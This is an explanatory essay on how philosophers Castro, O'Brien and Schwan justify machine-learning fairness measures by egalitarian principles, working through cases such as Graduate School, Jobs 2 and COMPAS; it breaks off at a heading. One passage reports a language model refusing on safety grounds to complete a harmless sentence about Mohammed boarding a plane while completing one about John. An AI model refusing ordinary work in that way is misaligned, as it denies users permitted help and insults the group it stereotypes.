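# Clinton Castro, David O'Brien and Ben Schwan on egalitarian principles and machine-learning fairness measures

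## How the authors think a fairness measure is justified

The philosophers Clinton Castro, David O'Brien and Ben Schwan ask which mathematical definition of fairness a machine-learning system should meet when its predictions are used to make decisions about people. Researchers have proposed more than twenty such definitions, and many of them conflict. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan hold that the right choice depends on which principle of equality matters in the setting, and that no definition they have examined matches any one principle in every setting.

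According to his University of Wisconsin–Madison staff page, Clinton Castro received his doctorate there in 2018 and is now an assistant professor in its Information School. When the three first presented their joint work in 2021, Castro was at Florida International University, O'Brien was in the philosophy department at Tulane, and Schwan was in the bioethics department at Case Western Reserve.

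Castro, O'Brien and Schwan got the idea for their argument from a workshop on algorithmic fairness in Copenhagen. They first published it as a one-page abstract, *Fairness and Machine Fairness* (2021), for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), and presented a poster with the same title on 20 May 2021, during AIES's *Poster session 4* (2021). The full article, "Egalitarian Machine Learning", appeared in the journal *Res Publica*, online in 2022 and in print in 2023. It has the same abstract, word for word, and the same account of justification. On the poster, Castro and colleagues gave each case only a few sentences. For the article, they rewrote several cases, spelled out the assumptions behind them and, in response to a reviewer, discussed whether "fair" means one thing or two.

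A prediction-based decision is a decision about a person that rests on a statistical prediction about them. For example, a bank deciding who gets a loan cannot see whether an applicant will repay, so it has a program estimate the chance of repayment from the records of past borrowers, and it lends to applicants who score high enough. The bank must not discriminate on protected attributes, such as race and sex. A fairness measure, or fairness metric, is a mathematically precise condition meant to determine whether the bank's system is fair. The simplest one, fairness through unawareness, requires that the program not use protected attributes as inputs. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, and counterfactual fairness requires that each applicant would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil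 Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that several attractive measures cannot all hold at once outside special cases, so the bank has to choose among them.

There is evidence for the worry behind these measures. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertising service was more likely to show ads hinting at an arrest record beside searches for names given mostly to Black babies, whether or not the advertiser had a criminal record on file under that name.

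### What "fairness" stands for

Researchers in fair machine learning usually call a system fair if and only if it does not wrongfully discriminate, so a fair system can still be very inaccurate. This definition leaves open what makes discrimination wrongful. On that question, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan start from a 2017 suggestion by Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, that "fairness" in this field is best understood as "a placeholder term for a variety of normative egalitarian considerations". One researcher may mean selection on merit, while another may mean an equal chance to acquire merit. If Binns is right, two different measures can both be correct, each in its own setting, and a measure that misses one egalitarian concern may still capture another.

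In a 2019 paper, Hoda Heidari, Michele Loi, Krishna Gummadi and Andreas Krause argued that certain fairness measures can naturally be read as formal versions of certain egalitarian principles. They added that a user has reason to select a measure only if it reflects what fairness requires in the case at hand. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan accept both points. They ask how far anyone can rely on a measure that seems to match a principle, and whether the bank may infer that it has honoured the principle if its system passes the measure.

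### From moral principles to a measure

In most arguments over fairness measures, someone describes a system, applies the measure, and asks whether the result seems right. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan think this leaves out the reasons that could justify the measure, and they arrange those reasons in layers.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan start from fundamental moral principles, such as the principle of utility, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. These principles, together with the facts about a particular context such as college admissions, determine which mid-level egalitarian principle applies there. This is a principle of equality that gets its authority from the fundamental principles. A fairness measure is appropriate if it passes the systems that are fair by the mid-level principle and fails those that are not, or comes close enough to doing so.

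In an example they call overly simplistic, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan suppose that the principle of utility is correct and that, in some context, total welfare is highest when everyone has an equal chance at a certain good. The principle "ensure each person has equal chances at obtaining some good" then applies in that context. A utilitarian would adopt this principle only because following it maximizes total welfare, and would drop it where it did not. Using a fairness measure in that context is appropriate if and only if the measure "best (or sufficiently)" approximates the verdicts of the equal-chances principle.

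The best available measure may still be a poor one, and two measures may both be good enough yet disagree about a particular system. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan set no threshold for how good a measure must be. They also give no rule for contexts in which several egalitarian principles apply at once, though they allow that a context may involve none. They do not commit themselves to any fundamental or mid-level principle, and the structure they propose is supposed to work whichever principles turn out to be correct.

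On their poster, Castro and colleagues had already drawn four consequences from this structure. One is that people who disagree about a measure may be disagreeing about something else. Two regulators who argue over the bank's system might differ about whether lenders should judge applicants on credit history alone or make some correction for unequal schooling. They might differ about utilitarianism, about why one group has lower incomes, or about how to derive a principle from a moral theory and a set of facts. Or they might agree on all of this and dispute only which formula comes closest to the principle.

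The quarrel over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, fits this description. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) recounts that ProPublica journalists called the program unfair because it falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with a high-risk score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Kong thinks the two sides hold different views of equality. On this reading, ProPublica assumes that society must spread the burden of mistaken labels evenly, while Northpointe requires only that the same score carry the same risk.

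Someone choosing a fairness measure can go wrong at any of the points where people can disagree. A bank might start from the right moral theory and the right facts, derive the right principle, and still pick a formula that does not fit it. Or it might pick a formula that fits a principle well, when that principle does not apply to lending. An intuition that the outcome is unfair does not by itself show which mistake the bank has made.

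Third, if a measure is right or wrong only for a context, then a counterexample or defense from one context, such as graduate admissions, does not show whether the measure is right for another, such as lending. This is a useful check on a literature that argues so much from single cases. It also limits what Castro, O'Brien and Schwan can conclude from their own cases.

The last, more hopeful consequence is that people can agree on a measure even if they disagree about more basic moral principles. A utilitarian and a contractualist (who asks which rules people could justify to one another) may endorse the same mid-level principle for college admissions for different reasons, and both may then accept a measure that tracks it. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan compare this with John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different moral outlooks converge on principles for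 a shared practical purpose.

### Testing a measure against a principle

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan pair fairness measures with egalitarian principles. For each pair, they ask whether satisfying the measure is sufficient for satisfying the principle, and whether it is necessary. They start with formal equality of opportunity, which requires that positions be open to all and go to the most qualified, and compare it with fairness through unawareness and then with equalized odds. They then compare counterfactual fairness with two more demanding principles, substantive equality of opportunity and luck egalitarianism.

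A measure is sufficient for a principle if every system that satisfies the measure also satisfies the principle. A single system that satisfies the measure but violates the principle refutes sufficiency. If the measure isn't sufficient, the bank can pass its audit and go on treating people unfairly. A measure is necessary if every system that satisfies the principle also satisfies the measure, so a single system that satisfies the principle but fails the measure refutes necessity. An auditor who relies on a measure that isn't necessary may condemn a system that has nothing wrong with it.

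Castro, O'Brien and Schwan answer no to both questions for every pair. One invented case is enough to refute a claim that something is always true, but it doesn't show how often a measure misleads in practice. They grant this and call the frequency an empirical matter beyond the scope of their paper, but insist that they modelled their cases on plausible real situations. They also assume from the start that each measure is perfectly fine to use in some contexts. They conclude from their negative answers that no existing measure suits every context, which is a fairly large step because they examined three measures and more than twenty exist. They leave open whether anyone could ever devise such a measure, though they doubt it.

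For their test, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan assume that people use a fairness measure in good faith. A measure is a formula with variables that the user must specify. With equalized odds, for instance, the user chooses which attributes are protected. A good-faith user connects the formula to the data by a fixed rule, taken from the egalitarian principle, and keeps to that rule across many cases. Without a fixed rule, some contrived choice of variables would always make the formula agree with the principle, and no mismatch could be found. The assumption also rules out mismatches that come from carelessness, such as a bank forgetting to list race, which would be too easy to find. Any mismatch that remains is one that a conscientious bank could run into.

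Philosophers have stated each egalitarian principle in many versions, so Castro, O'Brien and Schwan work with a generic version of each and do not try to settle which version is best. A mismatch between a measure and a principle therefore creates only a presumption against pairing them. A defender can still answer that the measure fits some more refined version of the principle.

One could also resist the cases by saying that the measures were never meant to detect all unfairness. Suppose a judge decides strictly on the two lawyers' arguments, but the poorer defendant could afford only a bad lawyer. Something about the situation as a whole is unfair, or unfair simpliciter, as philosophers put it, but the judge has decided fairly in a narrower sense. Perhaps a fairness measure, too, tests only the decision and not the background.

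Castro, O'Brien and Schwan answer that they built their cases so that the decision procedure itself accounts for part of the fairness or unfairness. A reader who still disagrees can use the cases to work out which principle expresses the narrow sense. They also doubt the comparison with the judge, because judges act within a long-standing social practice that we have good independent reason to keep, and the use of algorithms does not seem to belong to any such practice. This second reply is weak, since bank lending and university admissions are old practices with settled norms, and a predictive system usually takes over one step in them. The first reply is stronger, but it has to hold for each case.

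Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, give a similarly structured account for impact assessments and audits of AI systems, but they draw on conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that sets out to improve concepts. They ask why it is valuable to have a concept such as fairness, and answer that it guides how people deal with one another and so promotes harmony and trust. The assessor then picks the conception, or specific reading of the concept, that best serves this function in the context, breaks it into measurable parts and builds a metric from them. A conception plays roughly the same role as a mid-level principle, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp justify it by appeal to the concept's function, whereas Castro, O'Brien and Schwan appeal to moral principles and facts.

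Loans are another of their examples. A bank could aim for equal approval rates across groups or for equal false-positive rates, where a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. In simulations that Lydia Liu and others published in 2018, equal approval rates could harm the disadvantaged group because the bank lent to many people who could not afford the debt. Rawls's theory of justice permits certain inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, drawing on earlier work by Buijsman, conclude that the bank should focus on false positives, which harm borrowers most.

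The sufficiency question is a good check on this derivation. Two groups can have equally high false-positive rates, and then the worst-off group has gained nothing. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this. They say the rates should ideally be low as well as equal, and that if equal rates fail to serve the disadvantaged group, the bank can aim at that group's financial position directly. The bank is then following the principle itself, and the measure is a stand-in for it, which is also how Castro, O'Brien and Schwan regard measures.

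Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also expect that one concept will often need several metrics. They note that hiring by lottery gives everyone the same chance but still feels unfair because it ignores merit, so an assessor might add a separate check on how well the people selected later perform. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test measures one at a time, so their results don't rule out that two measures together could be sufficient for a principle when neither is sufficient alone.

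### Challenges to the egalitarian layer

Everything in the account depends on the mid-level egalitarian principle, and two recent papers bear on that principle from opposite sides. Neither is a reply to Castro, O'Brien and Schwan. Kong lists "Egalitarian Machine Learning" among works that draw on equality of opportunity but does not discuss it, and the other paper does not mention it.

Kong objects that research on fair machine learning mostly relies on distributive equality, the idea that people should have equal shares of goods such as opportunities. This idea explains what is wrong when a system withholds loans or jobs from a group, but not what is wrong with what Kong and others call representational harm, in which a system reinforces a group's inferior position. For example, Turkish pronouns have no gender, and translation programs that turned "She is a doctor" into Turkish and back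 often produced "He is a doctor". No one lost a loan as a result, and Kong instead locates the wrong in a hierarchy of esteem, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in holding that equality is fundamentally about how people relate to one another.

Kong argues that a distributive principle can't cover such cases by treating respect as one more good to share out equally, because esteem and standing exist between people and can't be divided. The demand that everyone receive equal respect also presupposes that all persons are moral equals, which is already the relational principle. Kong concludes that fair machine learning needs both distributive and relational equality.

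The account of justification allows for mid-level egalitarian principles that are not about distribution. In some contexts, the facts could make "do not entrench a group's inferior standing" the right principle. But all three principles that Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test concern who gets which advantages, so they have not shown whether any measure tracks a relational principle. Kong's examples give some reason for pessimism. One language model refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but readily completed one about John by having him go to Hawaii. Developers who remove harmful text may in this way create a new insult. Kong allows that there might be no strict metrics for representational harm. If there are none, the account implies that no measure is appropriate in some contexts.

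Many of Kong's examples also fall outside the account's scope, because a translation is not a decision about a person. Kong's YouTube example is within its scope. Gay, lesbian and transgender video makers alleged in a lawsuit that YouTube's algorithm wrongly flagged their videos as adult content and so cost them advertising income. Equal error rates would largely address that complaint, but it is much less clear that they would address Kong's further complaint that the flags marked these people as abnormal.

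The other challenge is that egalitarian principles are too demanding. In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, 2025), Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer argue that when people use a law, a guideline or a campaign to call an algorithm biased, they are making a moral demand that others fix it, compensate the victims or restrict its use. When a speaker has power over others, or is trying to exert it, such a demand is permissible only if no one could reasonably disagree with it; otherwise the speaker is pushing others around. They define disagreement as reasonable if it would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. The usual accounts of algorithmic bias presuppose that inequality is unjust in itself and that anyone who contributes to an unjust outcome acts wrongly. People can reasonably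 reject both claims, so demands that depend on them are impermissible.

The main example in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* is a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Human graders catch 90 per cent of serious cases. The program catches 97 per cent among one ethnic minority and 100 per cent among everyone else. An egalitarian must find at least something wrong with the new gap. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone have enough need not object, since every patient does better than before. If the program caught only 89 per cent of cases among the minority, below the existing standard of care, then egalitarians, utilitarians and libertarians would all have grounds to object, and a regulator could properly call the program biased.

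Castro, O'Brien and Schwan can partly answer this. Their fourth consequence also relies on an overlapping consensus, and Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, had already linked the justifications that algorithmic decision-makers owe people to the democratic ideal of public reason. But Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe a consensus between a utilitarian and a contractualist who both accept some egalitarian principle for the context, whereas Muralidharan and colleagues would also have to win over people who accept no such principle, and they defer to the least demanding reasonable view. That requirement is itself a contested moral claim, and a critic may ask whether it meets its own standard.

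If it does hold, it applies only to some users of fairness measures. Muralidharan and colleagues exempt a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to deploy, so a bank may choose its measure on egalitarian grounds, but a regulator may not. The regulator could still condemn a system that rejected a Black applicant and accepted a white one with an identical risk profile, because Muralidharan and colleagues argue that even libertarians must consider this wrong to count as reasonable. She would find it far harder to condemn a system that predicted repayment accurately but turned down more minority applicants because discrimination in schools and workplaces had weakened their finances. The more an egalitarian principle demands beyond equal treatment of equally qualified people, the less a regulator could use it to justify a measure.

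## Formal equality of opportunity, unawareness and equalized odds

Formal equality of opportunity is the least demanding principle that Castro, O'Brien and Schwan examine. They take its definition from Richard Arneson's *Equality of Opportunity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It requires that desirable positions be "open to all applicants", that selectors judge applications on their merits, and that the most qualified applicant get the position. The principle rules out nepotism and refusing to consider women, but it doesn't require anyone to help applicants become qualified.

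Merit depends on the position. For Arneson, an application has merit to the extent that choosing the applicant would advance the legitimate aims of the enterprise by permissible means. Race and sex are usually irrelevant to merit, though not always. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan say that a director casting the part of Martin Luther King may reasonably treat race as a qualification.

### Fairness through unawareness

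A regulator who wants banks to follow this principle might start by checking that their programs do not use race or sex as inputs, because a bank that sorts loan applicants by race is plainly not judging them on their merits. Fairness through unawareness requires only that programs leave out such inputs.

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use a case called Graduate School to show that passing this check is not sufficient. A graduate school gets too many applications to read by hand, so a machine-learning system makes the first cut. The system is not given applicants' race, but the school trained it on data heavily biased against a small minority, and other details in the applications reveal who belongs to that minority. The system learns the bias and discards some of the minority's applications. The school satisfies fairness through unawareness, yet these applicants fare no better than if they had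 never applied, simply because of their race.

Computer scientists already knew about this problem. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such revealing details "redundant encodings" and dismiss unawareness as ineffective because of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, also passes the check because it does not base its predictions on race.

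On their poster, Castro and colleagues used a different Graduate School case, in which the school required a test held only on a minority's religious holiday. The problem in that case was the test's date. In the later version the problem is the prediction itself, which makes it harder to dismiss as background unfairness.

In Jobs, the case against necessity, an employer gives applicants a free aptitude test on which members of a minority suffer from stereotype threat, meaning that anxiety about a stereotype of their group lowers their scores. These applicants are just as qualified as anyone else, so the employer adjusts their scores upward. This violates fairness through unawareness because it uses a protected attribute as an input, but if the adjustment is the right size, the jobs still go to the most qualified people. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan stipulate this effect for the example and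 do not claim that stereotype threat really works this way.

Castro gives a more realistic example in *Just Machines* (2022). In some places women reoffend less often than men. A risk score that ignores sex will overestimate the risk that women pose there, and judges who rely on it will treat women too harshly.

### Equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a better measure. It ignores the inputs and compares a system's predictions with the truth. Let y mean that a person really has the property in question, such as being qualified, let ŷ mean that the system predicts it, and let a mean that the person belongs to a protected group. Equalized odds requires both of these equations to hold, where the vertical bar means "given":

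P(ŷ | y, a) = P(ŷ | y, not a)

P(ŷ | not y, a) = P(ŷ | not y, not a)

Under the first equation, qualified people are equally likely to pass whatever their group, so the groups have equal true-positive rates. Under the second, the same is true of unqualified people, so the groups also have equal false-positive rates.

Formal equality of opportunity requires selectors to judge applicants on merit, and protected attributes are usually not merits. Equalized odds requires that those attributes make no difference to how well the system detects merit, so it seems to fit the principle. It would also flag the system in Graduate School, if someone could find out which of the rejected applicants were qualified.

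Hardt and colleagues called the first equation alone "equal opportunity", reasoning that people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. The name is still used. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, calls the true-positive rate the key component of equality of opportunity and interprets a lower rate for qualified women as "a core failure in providing equal opportunity".

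Graduate School 2 is meant to show that equalized odds is not sufficient for formal equality of opportunity. The school wants qualified applicants to have equal chances, so it makes equalized odds a constraint on its system. A disadvantaged minority values education highly, and its applicants are much more likely to be qualified than other applicants. Without the constraint, the system would have unequal error rates. It evens them out by rejecting some minority applicants who are probably qualified. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by making some people worse off. The school meets equalized odds, but it has turned some applicants away because of their group.

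The school could instead level up, by admitting more applicants from the majority. This would not satisfy the principle either, because the school would accept majority applicants on weaker evidence than it required from minority applicants. In both versions the school uses different cut-offs for different groups. The method that Hardt and colleagues recommend also does this, by taking an existing score and setting a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with an element of chance. In their defence, a perfectly accurate system always satisfies equalized odds, so the measure gives a school or a bank a reason to collect better data. Until it does, though, the rejected applicants in Graduate School 2 bear the burden of the system's mistakes.

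Castro and colleagues gave a simpler counterexample on their poster. Suppose a few members of the minority do sit the exam on their religious holiday, and the exam is perfectly accurate. Every qualified person who sits it passes and every unqualified person fails, so error rates are equal across the groups. Most of the minority still could not apply. The example shows, without any levelling down, that equalized odds covers only the people a system scores.

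### The numbers in Jobs 2

Jobs 2 is the case against necessity. An employer again uses a free aptitude test, and this one is highly but not perfectly accurate. Other employers discriminate against a minority, which leaves many of its qualified members looking for work. The minority's base rate, the share of its applicants who are qualified, is therefore higher than the majority's. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan supply these results:

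| Group and result | Qualified | Not qualified | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, passed | 180 | 20 | 90% of 200 |
| Minority, failed | 10 | 90 | 90% of 100 |
| Majority, passed | 45 | 5 | 90% of 50 |
| Majority, failed | 10 | 90 | 90% of 100 |

In each group, 90 per cent of the people who pass are qualified and 90 per cent of those who fail are unqualified. The test therefore satisfies calibration, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in every group. In symbols, P(y | ŷ, a) = P(y | ŷ, not a), and the same holds for people who fail.

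Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. In the minority, 180 of the 190 qualified applicants pass, a true-positive rate of 95 per cent. In the majority, 45 of 55 pass, or 82 per cent. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan compare only these rates, but the false-positive rates differ as well. Twenty of the minority's 110 unqualified applicants pass, or 18 per cent, against 5 of the majority's 95, or 5 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness instead defines the false-positive rate as the wrongly flagged share of everyone flagged, which here means everyone who passes. By that definition both groups would have a rate of 10 per cent, but the test would still violate equalized odds because the true-positive rates differ.

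Calibration and equalized odds conflict because of a simple identity. For any test that people pass or fail,

false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (qualified ÷ unqualified applicants) × (wrong passes ÷ right passes).

Calibration fixes the last factor at one ninth in both groups. The middle factor is 190/110, or about 1.7, for the minority and 55/95, or about 0.6, for the majority. The false-positive rate must then be 19 per cent of the true-positive rate in the minority and 6 per cent in the majority, so the two groups cannot match on both rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and independently Alexandra Chouldechova, proved general versions of this result. Apart from trivial cases, a test can satisfy both measures only if the groups have the same base rate or the test makes no mistakes. Ferrara (2026) concludes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*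 that anyone who uses such measures must choose a trade-off to suit the setting.

Different base rates and an imperfect test are not enough to produce unequal true-positive rates, though Castro, O'Brien and Schwan attribute the unequal rates to these two facts when they introduce Jobs 2. A test that passes 90 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people in every group is imperfect, but it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. With the applicants in Jobs 2, it would fail calibration, because a pass would mean a 94 per cent chance of being qualified in the minority and an 84 per cent chance in the majority. The violation of equalized odds in Jobs 2 follows only once Castro, O'Brien and Schwan add, with the table, that the test is calibrated.

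Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's table can be used to calculate what making Jobs 2 satisfy equalized odds would involve, though they do not do this themselves. To bring the minority down to the majority's rates, the employer would have to reject about 25 more qualified minority applicants and 14 more unqualified ones. Jobs 2 would then no longer be calibrated, because a rejected minority applicant would have a 25 per cent chance of being qualified, compared with 10 per cent for a rejected majority applicant.

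Even this assumes that the employer has scores detailed enough to separate qualified from unqualified applicants, since it must reject 14 of the 20 unqualified people who passed but only 25 of the 180 qualified ones. If it knows only who passed and who failed, it cannot reach those rates. Under the method of Hardt and colleagues, it would then change some results at random. One solution is to reject about 11 per cent of the minority applicants who passed and accept about 11 per cent of the majority applicants who failed. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 84 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16 per cent. About 21 qualified members of the minority lose their places, and about 11 people from the majority gain one, only one of whom is qualified.

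### Whether Jobs 2 meets the principle

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan say that Jobs 2 meets formal equality of opportunity because the employer considers everyone on their merits. One might object that the test is biased towards finding merit in the minority. They reply that the principle is compatible with statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals partly by accurate generalizations about their group.

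They rely here on Arneson, whose own example is much more troubling. In it, an employer knows that absenteeism is somewhat higher among young African Americans and sets aside all their applications. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arneson reasons that if the principle requires firms to treat everyone equally as a potential means of gain, this employer does not violate it, because finding out more about each applicant costs money. If that is right, the school in Graduate School violates the principle because its data were biased, and its system's ability to infer race would not be enough on its own.

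Jobs 2 may not need this defence. If discrimination elsewhere has left very strong minority candidates without work, the qualified minority applicants may be well above the required standard and so easier to identify with a test. The employer could then give everyone the same test with the same cut-off, without asking about group membership.

A principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari poses a greater difficulty for the case. It holds that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects depending on their socially salient and morally arbitrary traits. If being qualified is what justifies getting the job, the rule in Jobs 2 is unfair, because equally qualified people have prospects of 95 and 82 per cent. If the justifying feature is instead the evidence of qualification that the employer actually has, the objection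 loses its force. *Designing for Ethical AI* implies a harsher verdict, since on its reading of the true-positive rate the majority in Jobs 2 would be denied equal opportunity.

It is not obvious what these prospects refer to. Most such systems are deterministic, so given a particular applicant's answers, her own chance of passing the test is one or zero, not 82 per cent. Castro raised a related difficulty in a 2023 reply to the philosopher Sune Holm, who had derived measures of this kind from John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro objected that Broome's principle requires equal chances for actual individuals (abstract on PhilPeople).

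Castro's 2025 article *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning* proposes that each probability belongs to a hypothetical person who represents a social role, such as the qualified applicant from the majority. On this view, a decision-maker owes it to each real person to give their representative an appropriate probability of getting the good in question.

This gives the 82 per cent a meaning, but it does not by itself determine which measure to use. Equalized odds compares representatives of qualified applicants, whereas calibration compares representatives of applicants who passed. It is also not obvious how finely to divide the roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to unless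 it is perfectly accurate. A pass in Jobs 2 means the same for the minority and the majority, but it might mean something different for applicants over fifty.

### Why COMPAS gets a different verdict

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan separately claim that the test in Jobs 2 is fair, and calibration is only one of their reasons. The test is also accurate, and it benefits the worst-off group without harming it, which reduces an inequality that other employers created. COMPAS is calibrated too, but they think it is unfair there to give up equalized odds for calibration.

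Castro explains the difference with an invented risk score called ASTROLABE, which labels 200 of 300 Black defendants and 50 of 150 white defendants as high risk. In each group, 80 per cent of high-risk defendants and 20 per cent of low-risk defendants are later rearrested, so the score is calibrated. But it wrongly labels as high risk 33 per cent of the Black defendants who are not rearrested (40 of 120) and 11 per cent of the white ones (10 of 90). (Castro puts the contrast at 2/15 against 1/15, but those are shares of all defendants in each group.) In Jobs 2 the test likewise picks out 200 of 300 people in one group and 50 of 150 in the other. Apart from accuracy, the main difference is that the people picked out in Jobs 2 get a job, while those ASTROLABE labels high risk may stay in jail.

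In another of Castro's cases, Violent Offense, a calibrated score wrongly labels men as high risk more often than women, and the people it labels high risk receive vouchers for free, optional anger counselling. This seems fair. In Violent Offense Two, people labelled high risk are denied bail, and the designer sets a lower threshold for labelling women high risk so that the false-positive rates match. Castro finds this deeply unfair, even though the rates are equal.

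Castro also objects that Northpointe defended COMPAS using data on rearrest, which is not the same as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for crimes that both groups commit equally often, a score can be calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate the danger that Black defendants pose. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that if discriminatory judgments produced the labels, a better result on a fairness measure does not show that anyone has achieved justice. In Jobs 2, by contrast, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan stipulate who is really qualified.

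Castro infers that calibration isn't necessary for fairness. Suppose a corrected score, SEXTANT, adjusts for biased policing. It would violate calibration, because Black defendants rated low-risk would still be rearrested more often than white defendants with the same rating, but that would hardly make it unfair. This argument is weaker than it seems, because SEXTANT fails calibration to rearrest but might well be calibrated to actual reoffending. The philosopher Brian Hedden, who argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure necessary for fairness, could therefore accept SEXTANT without giving up his view.

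The different verdicts show that Castro, O'Brien and Schwan judge Jobs 2 by more than formal equality of opportunity, which does not require reducing inequality or sparing the worst off. If the groups in the table were reversed, a privileged majority would have the higher base rate because it went to better schools, and the test would find 95 per cent of its qualified members but only 82 per cent of the minority's. The employer would still consider everyone on the same evidence, so formal equality of opportunity would be satisfied as well as before. Yet the test would now widen an existing gap, and the reasons that made it seem fair would no longer apply. The paper gives someone who accepts only the formal principle grounds to say that Jobs 2 meets it, but no grounds to treat the two versions differently.

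### Is formal equality of opportunity the right principle?

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan agree that the formal principle is not enough, and argue for this with the example Graduate School 3. A graduate school requires a difficult test, and members of disadvantaged minorities do poorly on average because they cannot afford the preparation. Everyone may apply, and the scores track how well prepared applicants are, which is what the school selects for. The school therefore satisfies formal equality of opportunity, but its system still seems unfair. A reader who thinks that a fair decision need not correct an unfair background can resist this verdict, and the three do not settle that dispute.

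In Jobs 3 they argue that formal equality of opportunity is not necessary for fairness either. Minority applicants are less likely to be qualified because of unequal schooling, and the majority's advantage does not come from hard work. Some unqualified people the employer hired in the past learned on the job. The employer therefore builds a system to predict which applicants will either arrive qualified or learn quickly. To avoid perpetuating the inequality, it chooses among them by lottery and does not try to pick the most qualified. Arneson agrees that a lottery violates the principle wherever an employer could feasibly rank applicants by merit. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan claim only that one could fill in the details so that the system is fair.

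On the poster, minority applicants in Jobs 3 did not know that they were welcome to apply. The published version omits this detail, which would have broken the principle in a second way, since Arneson requires firms to advertise jobs in advance. How far the lottery itself departs from the principle depends on how narrowly one defines merit. If reducing inequality is among the employer's legitimate aims, an applicant who would serve that aim is to that extent better qualified on Arneson's definition, and the lottery may not depart from the principle as far as it first appears. This argument is harder to apply to Graduate School 3, where the school has chosen the best-prepared applicants and the complaint is that only some applicants could buy their preparation.

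## Substantive equality of opportunity and counterfactual fairness

Graduate School 3 met the formal principle even though only some applicants could afford to prepare for the test. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan therefore turn to substantive equality of opportunity, again using Arneson's definition. This principle keeps the requirements of the formal one and adds that everyone must have "sufficient opportunity to develop the qualifications" needed for a successful application.

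Arneson explains the addition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a story from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A hereditary warrior class opens its ranks to anyone who passes a test of military prowess, but only the rich pass, because everyone else is badly fed. Better food, scholarships and a coach in every village would at some point give the poor a real chance, though rich parents could still hire private fencing tutors. A principle of sufficient opportunity allows that remaining advantage. Rawls's principle, which he calls fair equality of opportunity, rules it out by requiring that people with the same native talent and the same ambition have the same prospects, wherever in society they start.

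Castro, O'Brien and Schwan use the term "substantive equality of opportunity" and quote the version of the principle that contains the word "sufficient". But in their commentary they sometimes write as if the principle required equal opportunities, which is closer to Rawls. Their counterexamples depend on this difference.

### What counterfactual fairness requires

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan pair substantive equality of opportunity with counterfactual fairness, a measure that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It compares the prediction a person receives with the one they would have received as a member of a different group. This differs from comparing applicants of different races who have the same grades. If racism lowers grades, a person would have had different grades as a member of another group, and the measure takes that into account.

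Working out what would have happened requires a causal model, a description of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl and build one from three parts: background variables (U), which nothing else in the model causes; observable variables, such as race and grades; and an equation that gives each observable variable's value from its causes. One can draw the model as boxes joined by arrows. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* that this removes every arrow into the variable but leaves the arrows out of it, so the variable's effects still spread through the model.

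Let A stand for a person's protected attributes, X for the other observed features and Ŷ for the prediction. Write Ŷ(A←a′, U) for the prediction the person would get if one set A to a′ and let everything that depends on A change with it. Counterfactual fairness requires that

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A could take. Both sides are conditional on the person's actual features, because those features are the evidence about the person's background variables.

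A model can satisfy fairness through unawareness without being counterfactually fair. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone satisfies unawareness but overcharges members of that race. If it also uses race, it can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and in a simple linear model its prices are then counterfactually fair.

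### Jones applies to law school

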